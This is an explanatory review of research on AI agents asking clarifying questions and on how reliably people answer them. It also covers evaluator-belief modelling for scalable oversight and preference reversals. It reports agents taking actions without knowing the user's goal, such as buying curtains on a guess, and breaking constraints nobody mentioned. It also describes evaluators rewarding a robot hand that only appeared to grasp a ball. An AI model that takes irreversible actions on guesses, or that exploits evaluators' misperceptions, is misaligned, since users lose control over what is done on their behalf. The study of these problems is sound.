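The CircleClar method estimates which answers a model can reliably produce. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?", and then answers that question afresh several times. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This helps filter out random variation between samples, because the model is unlikely to repeat a wild guess consistently. However, a wrong answer will still pass the check if the model gives it consistently.

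The model should then ask the user if several answers are left, answer if there is one, and decline if there are none. This rule makes sense for a system that can only use what it knows, but it serves the user less well. Someone who has just watched the 1967 film would be told "Scarlett Johansson", with no hint that the question had another meaning. This is another failure of realizability, because the intended reading was never on the list.

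A model may also recognise that there are two films without being able to name the older one's cast. It could still ask which film the user means, then look up the cast or say that it can't answer. CircleClar would miss this chance to ask because it counts only readings that the model can answer. Tang and colleagues leave it to future work to separate recognising a reading from being able to answer it.

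## How often language models ask, and what it gains

A model can recognise that a question has two readings and still answer it without asking which one the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured both abilities on the same 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, ten models answered the questions, and Su and Cardie counted how many replies asked for clarification. In another, they asked the models outright whether each question was ambiguous. Five of the models did as follows:

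| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o recognised four in five of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only one in 200. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is real, but the first figure overstates how well GPT-4o recognises ambiguity, because it also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. In the first test, the models were instructed to answer directly, which probably made them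 ask less, and all ten models are now old.

Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models gave more correct answers, but none asked for clarification of ambiguous questions more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. Su and Cardie suspect that the passages mainly signal that a question is answerable. That may explain why most models called fewer questions ambiguous, but by the paper's figures, nine of the ten also became slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

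Su and Cardie blame training, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and gives a model little reason to express uncertainty. This fits an older argument about ambiguity identification, which holds that a fairly capable system could predict how a person would respond to two rival classifications of an unfamiliar picture. It could therefore notice the ambiguity, and the hard part would be giving it a reason to ask. One reply is that a system can't use its knowledge of what people want while it is still working out what a "person" or a "want" is. The reply has less force for language models, which learn a great deal about people from text before anyone gives them a task. Still, these ten models seem to have had both problems, since they often misjudged which questions were ambiguous and rarely asked even when they judged correctly.

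### Carrying on without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in three simulated settings (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop) and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions and current options, and the prompt explicitly allowed it to ask the user a question.

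GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, acted without asking in 81 per cent of its responses in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop. The laboratory has a built-in command for looking up the task, and Liu and colleagues counted using it as asking, which may explain the laboratory's lower figure. The four other models also acted without asking in most of their responses, except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the laboratory.

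Some models noticed that details were missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions in the shop that it didn't have a usable task. A language model judged that all 920 depended on the missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page for curtains after an earlier step had selected grey. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that grey must be right ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought the curtains.

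That inference is understandable, because the earlier steps came from an agent that did have a task. But a purchase can be hard to undo, and asking first would have had no drawback. Many of the household actions were less risky, such as opening a cupboard, which might serve several goals.

The agent asked much less often when the next step looked obvious. For example, once it had picked up a phone and reached a closed safe, the natural next step was to open the safe. In such household situations, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a destination. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a similar problem. Both agents seem to have asked when they didn't know what to do next, which can be long after they have lost track of what the person wants.

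### What an answer is worth to an agent

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain by asking on long tasks, which the findings above don't show. They started with tasks that agents could complete or nearly complete, and removed one or two pieces of information from each, such as which file to use or what makes a customer a "top" customer. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. The agents always failed some tasks, had mixed results on others, and reliably guessed what was missing on the rest. The final set of 285 tasks includes all three kinds.

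Agents attempted each task three times with nobody to ask, and three times with a tool for sending the user a question. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded:

| Tasks | Model | Attempts with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool | Questions per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 14 |
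| Online tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 7 |
| Online tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 6 |
| Online tools | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 6 |
| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% | 13 |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% | 17 |
| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% | – |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% | – |

With complete instructions, these models solved between 87 and 100 per cent of the original tasks, so on the online tools the answers recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing details. The models also asked far more often than those in Su and Cardie's tests. They are newer, but they also had a tool made for asking, and the same model's rate could vary widely between kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 per cent of its attempts with online tools and in 11 per cent of its attempts at code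 repair. It may have asked less in code repair because a repository often contains clues to a missing detail. But GPT-5.2 solved 22 more repair tasks when it could ask, so the clues were not always enough.

On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated software company, the tool added only 4 to 7 percentage points, even though Sonnet asked in 79 per cent of its attempts. Even with complete instructions, the models solved only 54 to 69 per cent of these tasks. Small differences may also be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the code repair tasks, yet its score for partial progress was 7 points higher when the tool was available.

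The large gains with online tools also partly reflect the choice of tasks. In trial runs, agents always failed half of these tasks when the information was missing. The figures measure how much an answer helps when the agent needs it, but everyday instructions may leave out needed information much less often.

### What questions cost

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more online-tool tasks when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. A language model that reviewed the exchanges judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent of the attempts in which it asked anything. The reviewing model also found fault with the wording in 97 per cent of those attempts, most often because GPT-5.2 had combined several questions into one. The Gemini models more often asked too little.

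Pu and colleagues compare models by the gain per question. This ratio helps to spot wasted questions, but a model can score well on it by asking very rarely. In the simulated company, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio because it asked in only 18 per cent of its attempts. It gained 4.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 with a ratio a third as high. The ratio is also an average, so it can't show whether the next question is worth asking, which is what an agent has to decide.

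Pu and colleagues came closer to answering that with an experiment that varied the description of the user. They added a note about the user's availability to Sonnet's prompt and reran the 300 attempts with online tools. Without asking any questions, the agent had reached 39.3 per cent of the checkpoints that mark progress through the tasks.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints reached |
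|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent adjusts how often it asks to the user's availability. When a note said the user was very busy, it asked a third fewer questions than with no note, and each added about 0.13 points. The 62 extra questions it asked without the note added about 0.11 points each, and the further 80 it asked when the user was waiting added only 0.03 each. So the warning not to disturb the user prevented many questions that were almost as useful as the ones it still asked, while the invitation to ask produced mostly minor ones.

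The agent also seems somewhat able to tell which questions matter. It asked about once per attempt when it needed the information and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when it could guess the information and the user was busy. But the prompts only described the burden of asking, and nobody measured how much time or patience a question would take. Pu and colleagues leave a full value-of-information calculation, with a realistic estimate of the burden of interruptions, to future work.

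### Gaps that don't stop the work

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions that omit something with instructions that are vague about it. Each of its 48 computer tasks had six defective versions, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either missing or ambiguous. Context includes details such as which data to use, and constraints are rules such as which files the agent may open. Five models attempted the tasks in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with tools and manage what it sees, for a total of 20,160 runs including repeats. An agent succeeded only if it finished the intended task and obeyed all the intended constraints, including any that the instruction left out.

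Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete instruction.

| Instruction | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
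| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous because they assume that a single request would supply all the missing information. Even so, replies would have recovered well under half of the loss in every case.

A missing goal did more harm than an ambiguous one, but the estimated gain from replies was also more than three times as large for missing goals, which suggests that agents noticed them more often. Pu and colleagues similarly found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led their agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete omission could alert them that something was missing.

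When the instructions left out a constraint instead, the agents finished the tasks as often as with complete instructions, but they kept to the missing rules in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. Since no run succeeded, the estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4 per cent of runs. A person who forgets to mention a rule still needs it kept, though it would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned, and Huang and colleagues had deliberately supplied tools that broke the rules.

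An agent can finish a job without noticing that it has broken a prohibition it didn't know about, whereas it can't get far without a goal. The imaginary hospital system had the same problem with prohibitions when none of its four hypotheses concerned consent. Constraints are easier to ask about when the work depends on them. In Pu and colleagues' tests with online tools, the missing constraints included thresholds and selection criteria, such as what counts as a "top" customer. When a constraint was missing, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 per cent of tasks by itself and 78 per cent when it could ask.

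How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. Averaged over the six kinds of defect, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 27 per cent of runs, compared with 9 to 11 per cent in the other three harnesses. The differences between the five models were smaller.

### Reports that answer a different question

A wrong assumption can be harder to notice in a long report than in a program, which may fail a test. Deep research agents search the web and write such reports, with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out when they use one. Three junior researchers asked an agent questions from their own work and reworded any question whose answer didn't satisfy them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version included information missing from the first. The most common omission was the scope, such as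 the period, place or population. The other omissions were precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and sorted the responses of three agents into *ask*, *assume* (the agent states an assumption and continues) and *unaware*. With all the details removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps in 48 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, and the two models trained specifically for deep research asked in at most 2 per cent.

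The answers to these questions scored 26 to 65 per cent lower on how well they met the original request, but their citations were no less accurate. One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, the report was mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, even though its citations were sound.

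Some agents stated an assumption, as a compromise between asking and guessing. In three of the four conditions, their reports lost more quality than those of agents that hadn't noticed anything unclear. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when the request is especially unclear. If so, stating the assumption may not have caused the loss. The score also doesn't measure the main benefit, which is that the reader can see the assumption and correct it. Agents that asked questions got no reply, so the study can't show how much an answer would have improved their reports.

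### A user who knows the whole instruction

Pu and colleagues' agents got replies from another language model, which had the original instruction and the pieces missing from the agent's version. It answered questions about those pieces and told the agent to use its best judgement about everything else. Several of the methods for training models to ask questions also rely on simulated users.

A simulated user allows hundreds of attempts under the same conditions, but it also makes asking unusually productive. It always has the answer, keeps responding however many questions it gets, and can easily handle five questions asked at once, where a person might answer only the first. Its other reply, "Use your judgement", also helps because it shows the agent that a detail wasn't among the missing pieces, which a real user may not know.

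The greatest difference may be that the simulated user has a complete instruction from the start. The junior researchers often supplied the missing scope or term only after reading an unsatisfactory report. If the agent had asked them at the start, some might have had no answer, or one they would later have changed. This problem is separate from mistakes in the answers people do give. But a real user might volunteer useful information the agent hadn't thought to ask for, which the simulated user was not allowed to do.

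### Coding agents in use

Some evidence comes from real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons it stopped were:

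| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was explicitly about a vague request, although offering a choice between approaches can also settle an ambiguity. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have happened because Claude didn't ask a question it should have.

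The figures don't show whether the questions were useful. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also sorted the reasons itself, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

Experienced users were more likely than new users to let Claude act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to prefer correcting it along the way to checking everything in advance. That is sensible when mistakes can be reversed, and most of them probably could be. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An agent that could identify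 these actions and asked before each one would interrupt someone about once every 125 actions.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. OpenAI uses its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour, to tell the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask "as appropriate" (OpenAI, October 2025 version). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a similar guideline from the document, to state assumptions and ask questions when appropriate.

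The idea of sensitive actions would suit the robot gardener, which had reason to ask about the path but not about the vegetable bed. "As appropriate" leaves the model to weigh an interruption against a possible mistake, and Pu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a sentence about the user's schedule can change that decision a great deal. The rule also works only if the model detects that it is making an assumption. The agents with missing constraints mostly didn't, so they would have treated a forbidden file like any other.

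## Whether people answer reliably in unfamiliar cases

An agent that asks a person about an assumption still needs a reliable answer. Interpretations of a goal mostly agree about everyday cases, so a system that looks for disagreement tends to find it in strange cases, where the person has the least experience. Some cases are new to the system but familiar to people. For example, a system that has only seen tanks in sunshine may not recognize one under cloud, but anyone could label it. Other cases are hard for people too, such as deciding whether a diamond is still in its vault after someone has ground it to dust.

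This also makes it easy to overestimate how reliable people are. Suppose someone answers 99 per cent of ordinary cases correctly but only 60 per cent of strange ones. A test on randomly chosen cases, nearly all of them ordinary, would put their accuracy at about 99 per cent. A system that asks only about the strange cases would get wrong answers 40 per cent of the time. Designers can keep the questions recognisable, as ReQueST's realism penalty does, but this can keep the system from asking about the cases that matter.

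Answers go wrong for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Source of error | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Pressing the wrong button | Asking again |
| Limited attention | Watching the laptop and overlooking the person beside it | Saying what to look at |
| Missing fact | Not knowing that a treatment has a fatal side effect | Supplying the fact |
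| Misunderstanding the case shown | Mistaking a hand in front of a ball for a hand holding it | A better view, or allowing for the mistake |

### Slips and the Boltzmann-rational model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined 72 conversations in which people got a hard two-choice question right although the language model they consulted had favoured the wrong answer beforehand. In four of them, the person apparently meant to give the other answer and was right by accident. The sample excludes slips that turned a right answer into a wrong one, so four in 72 is not an error rate. But these cases show that slips happen even when people spend about seven minutes on each question.

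The Boltzmann-rational answer model treats every error as a kind of slip. Its full form adds a number β, which says how reliably the person chooses, to the formula for comparing trajectories:

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options. The earlier formula had β set to 1. If A is better by 2 points, the person picks it 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when it is 0.5, 88 per cent when it is 1 and 98 per cent when it is 2.

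The model is convenient, but it assumes that the person sees both options as they are, knows what will follow from each, and takes everything relevant into account. It usually uses the same β for familiar and unfamiliar cases. It also implies that whenever β is above zero, people are more likely than not to choose the better option, so asking enough times would always reveal which option is better.

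In practice, repeating a question may help much less. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time. If every rating had the same independent chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual majority votes averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence and were right only 80.6 per cent of the time. The errors were concentrated on certain sentences, either because people could only guess or because the same thing misled most of them.

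### Telling people what to look at

Inattention can reverse a person's answer even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose a robot shows a user two ways of carrying coffee. Option A keeps the cup further from a laptop, which gains 1 point for the user, but brings it closer to a person, which loses 2 points. With β at 1, a user who considers both would pick A 27 per cent of the time, while a user who notices only the laptop would pick A 73 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes full attention would underestimate how much the user cares about distance from people.

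Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β in each question:

P(A) = exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(A)) / (exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(A)) + exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(B)))

Here φₗ measures feature *l* in a movement, wₗ is the weight the person gives that feature, and βₗ is how much the feature influences this answer. If βₗ is zero, the person chooses as if the feature didn't exist.

Their robot first learns from demonstrations, and sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected, and those that have nothing to do with the task. It uses this diagnosis to build an *informed prior*, a corrected starting belief about the weights:

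- For well-taught features, it keeps the estimate from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it throws the estimate away and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, which a language model identifies from the task description, it assumes weights close to zero.

The second step matters because poor teaching can leave a robot with a wrong belief, which is worse than having none. Someone who forgets about the person at the desk moves the arm much as someone who doesn't care about them would, so a standard learner infers that the teacher doesn't care and uses its first questions to correct that belief. With the informed prior, nearly all the uncertainty is about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about pairs of movements that differ in those features.

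The robot also tells the user which features to look at and sets β to zero for the others, so that it infers nothing about them from the answer.

A simulated robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. The informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The gain was largest after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

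The explanations had a drawback in these simulations. When only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. A user who looks only at the distance to the person never shows how that distance should trade off against anything else.

Twelve people then took part in a user study with the coffee scene. Each tried all four combinations of the two ideas, the informed prior and the explanations, and did two tasks of ten questions per combination. Both ideas had large benefits. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for the prior and 0.87 for the explanations (p < 0.001 for each).

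Participants found the questions easier with an explanation (p = 0.002), better understood the purpose of the questions (p = 0.026) and reported a lower workload (p = 0.002). But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having an explanation. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without being told which to focus on.

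This is good evidence that directing attention helps people apply a goal they already know. The researchers told participants the four objectives, such as keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop, and gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features. If a robot had the wrong list, its explanation could draw people's attention away from the feature that mattered.

### The mirror-imaged dog

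Careful attention doesn't help someone who lacks a crucial fact. One example, from the comments on the online essay *Implications of automated ontology identification*, is a robot surgeon whose plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality, and living things on Earth depend on particular forms.

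An owner who has never heard of chirality would look at the result and call the dog healthy. Even after it died, a post-mortem would show nothing wrong with its organs. The owner wants the dog to live, so their values are not at fault.

The Boltzmann-rational model fails badly here, because it predicts the fewest errors when one option is far better than the other. Suppose the system initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to the owner wanting a dog that will survive, and 10 per cent to the owner wanting "a dog with normal-looking organs". It assumes that an owner who cares about survival would reject the plan 95 per cent of the time, and that one who cares about normal-looking organs would accept it just as often. If the owner accepts, the probability of "survive" falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent.

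The system could avoid this by asking whether the owner would accept a dog that can't eat any food on Earth. The owner would immediately say no, because the question describes the strange case in terms of a consequence they understand. But the system has to pick that consequence out of countless others. Mirror-imaging a diamond would do no harm, so the system needs to know something about what people value in dogs and in diamonds to tell when the change is worth mentioning.

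### Modelling what the evaluator believes

People can also misread what they see. In a 2017 experiment, an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people judged its attempts on video. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose giving the system a model of the evaluators' beliefs, so that it can attribute their feedback to what they thought they saw.

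Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. The evaluator values feature ω at R(ω). The true value of a trajectory ξ and the evaluator's rating of an observation o, such as a video, are then

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω)·R(ω)  and  G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω)·R(ω).

Here λ is the degree to which the feature is present, and ε is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a video because the hand appears to grasp the ball, when it is only in front of it. A system that takes the rating at face value learns that putting the hand in front of the ball is worth 10 points. If the system accounts for the evaluator's mistaken belief, it instead learns that grasping is worth 10 points and that the hand's actual position earned none.

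Some ambiguity can remain. Suppose the hand sometimes scratches the ball, but the camera is too far away for anyone to suspect it. Every rating then gives the value of a scratch zero weight, so the ratings fit any value. If a close-up later convinces the evaluator that the hand has both grasped and scratched the ball, and they give it 4 points, then a scratch must be worth 4 − 10 = −6, since a grasp is worth 10. The system can now also value a scratch without a grasp, which nobody has ever rated, by the same arithmetic as in the traveller example.

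Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if scaling, adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the evaluator believed they saw can produce every combination that can occur. The system has to know what the evaluator believed, but those beliefs don't have to be true.

An exact model of a person's beliefs is hard to build, since nobody can list all the features the person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model is enough if it can express every set of values and ratings that the person's true belief model allows. This holds if a linear formula can translate the model's features into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs. If the model also leaves no ambiguity, it can replace the true one. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, because other researchers have found linear translations from the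 internal workings of language models to features that people understand.

The proposal could handle the dog case. A system that modelled the owner's ignorance would interpret "healthy" as praise for health, and would reject the plan once it predicted starvation. The proposal also offers a way to distinguish what is true from what the person would call true, which feedback about behaviour can't provide by itself. But it is still only a theory, and a system with a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs could do harm. For example, it might assume that the evaluator knew the ball was out of the hand's grip and liked it that way.

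### How well people judge beyond their expertise

Recent experiments have measured how accurately people judge AI output or answer hard questions, and whether help from an AI improves their accuracy. In the fact-checking study, people could search the web, and Jain and colleagues looked separately at the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence in its verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on subjects ranging from specialist science to deception, and separately on questions where the AI had low confidence. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, before and after they talked to a language model.

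| Study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, sentences where the AI was unsure (majority votes) | 71.3% | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions where the AI was unsure | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues, all questions | 55% | 75% | 71% |

The first two rows matter most for a system that asks people when it is unsure. In fact-checking, the AI was more accurate than people overall, but people did better on the sentences where its confidence was low. Letting the AI decide the high-confidence cases and people decide the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

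In the tests by Xu and colleagues, people did worse than the AI even where the AI was unsure. In the wider test, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. The best way of combining their answers added just 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A likely reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers could look things up, whereas many of the other questions needed expert knowledge. The participants were members of the public, so specialists might have done much better. But an AI's uncertainty is not evidence that the person knows the answer.

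Accuracy also depends on the kind of help people get. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds, and only one significantly improved individual accuracy on the difficult sentences. It showed people search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's own verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 85 per cent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

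As people gained experience, their individual accuracy without help on the whole set of sentences rose from 75.1 per cent in the first round to 82.7 per cent in the last. By then, the evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output reduced it. Practice may also explain part of the 84.5 per cent in the table, since those ratings came later than the unaided ones.

People also tended to follow the AI in the other two studies. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People often settled on the first suggestion even when the second was right. In Recchia and colleagues' study, talking to the AI multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when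 it was wrong. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, though not overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching online themselves.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with long texts but not with detecting deception. In one conversation about gardening, an AI might have been acting suspiciously, but the smaller questions were about the gardening advice, so nobody had to consider whether the AI was being deceptive.

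All these questions have a correct answer that someone can look up, but a question about a person's goal may not. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about their own preferences. That is reasonable for what someone ultimately wants, but the dog's owner knew best what they wanted for their pet and still gave the wrong answer, because the question also depended on biology.

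### Extending easy answers one case at a time

If people are unreliable in strange cases, a system might ask only about easy ones and work out the rest. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that this can't come with a guarantee. It considers a method that learns to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", from people's answers in easy cases. The argument has five premises:

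1. Every case under consideration has a correct answer.
2. People answer perfectly in a set of easy cases, and can tell which cases belong to it.
3. The method is safe, meaning that it never says yes when the correct answer is no.
4. It generalises, meaning that it says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.
5. It can do the same again for any larger set of settled cases.

The third premise implies that the new "yes" must be correct, so that case can join the easy ones. The fifth premise implies that the method can then settle another case. The process can stop only when no cases are left, so a limited set of easy answers would settle every case, however strange.

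The essay treats this conclusion as too good to be true, because people extend their concepts to new cases according to their purposes. At a paragliding event, for example, the organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots until a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. They could sensibly classify the newcomer in several ways, and chose according to what they wanted the distinction for. Answers to simple factual questions contain no information about such purposes. The essay therefore suggests, without proof, that no method can be both safe and able to generalise from a narrow set of easy cases.

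Several readers replied that repetition can't create information, so the method's final conclusion must already follow from the first set of answers. The essay's defenders accepted this, but said it doesn't settle how much information those answers contain, since the repetitions might just be steps in one long calculation.

Others disputed the safety premise. If the method is wrong once in 1,024 cases and runs for about half a million steps, the chance that every label is correct is about 1 in 10²²³. One could train several versions on different sensors and accept a "yes" only when they all agree, but this helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

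Another reader showed that a process can keep settling new cases forever without reaching them all. Suppose a classifier can judge short essays, and handles a longer one by deleting a space at the end. Each round settles essays with one more trailing space, so the process can continue forever without judging an essay that is long because it has more words. Those defending the original argument responded by suggesting a stronger fourth premise, under which each round settles a fixed share of the remaining cases.

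A more basic objection is that two different situations can produce the same easy answers but require different answers in a hard case. A safe method would have to refuse that case. The reply was that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning, which can tell cats from dogs. But an ordinary classifier doesn't promise never to be wrong, and a KWIK learner, which does, has to say "I don't know" in this situation. This seems the most damaging objection to settling everything from easy answers, and it supports the essay's suspicion even without repetition.

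The method may not have to settle every case. Some readers would exclude cases without a clear answer, such as the diamond ground to dust, or let the method label them "ambiguous". A system that protects the diamond could then choose plans that keep it whole. Another reader suggested a detector for unfamiliar cases. If every pilot so far had both a license and experience, or had neither, the system could detect a pilot with only one of the two and decline to judge.

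Both suggestions depend on recognising which changes matter. A diamond in a new position is also unfamiliar in a sense, and a system that stopped for every such change would be useless. But a system that treated mirror-imaging as another change of position would go ahead with the operation on the dog.

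## When the question shapes the answer

The dog's owner answers wrongly but has a clear goal before anyone asks, which is for the dog to live. Most methods for choosing queries also assume that the person already has a goal, and they treat the answer as evidence about it, though perhaps noisy or ill-informed. But psychologists have found that people partly work out what they prefer while they are answering. They have also found that asking for the same preference in two different ways can produce opposite answers, so a system that chooses the question may also be choosing its own goal.

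### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

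The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should also ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1 per cent. Random slips can't explain this difference, because they would have produced about as many reversals in each direction. The students also weren't indifferent, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

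Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning can count for more.

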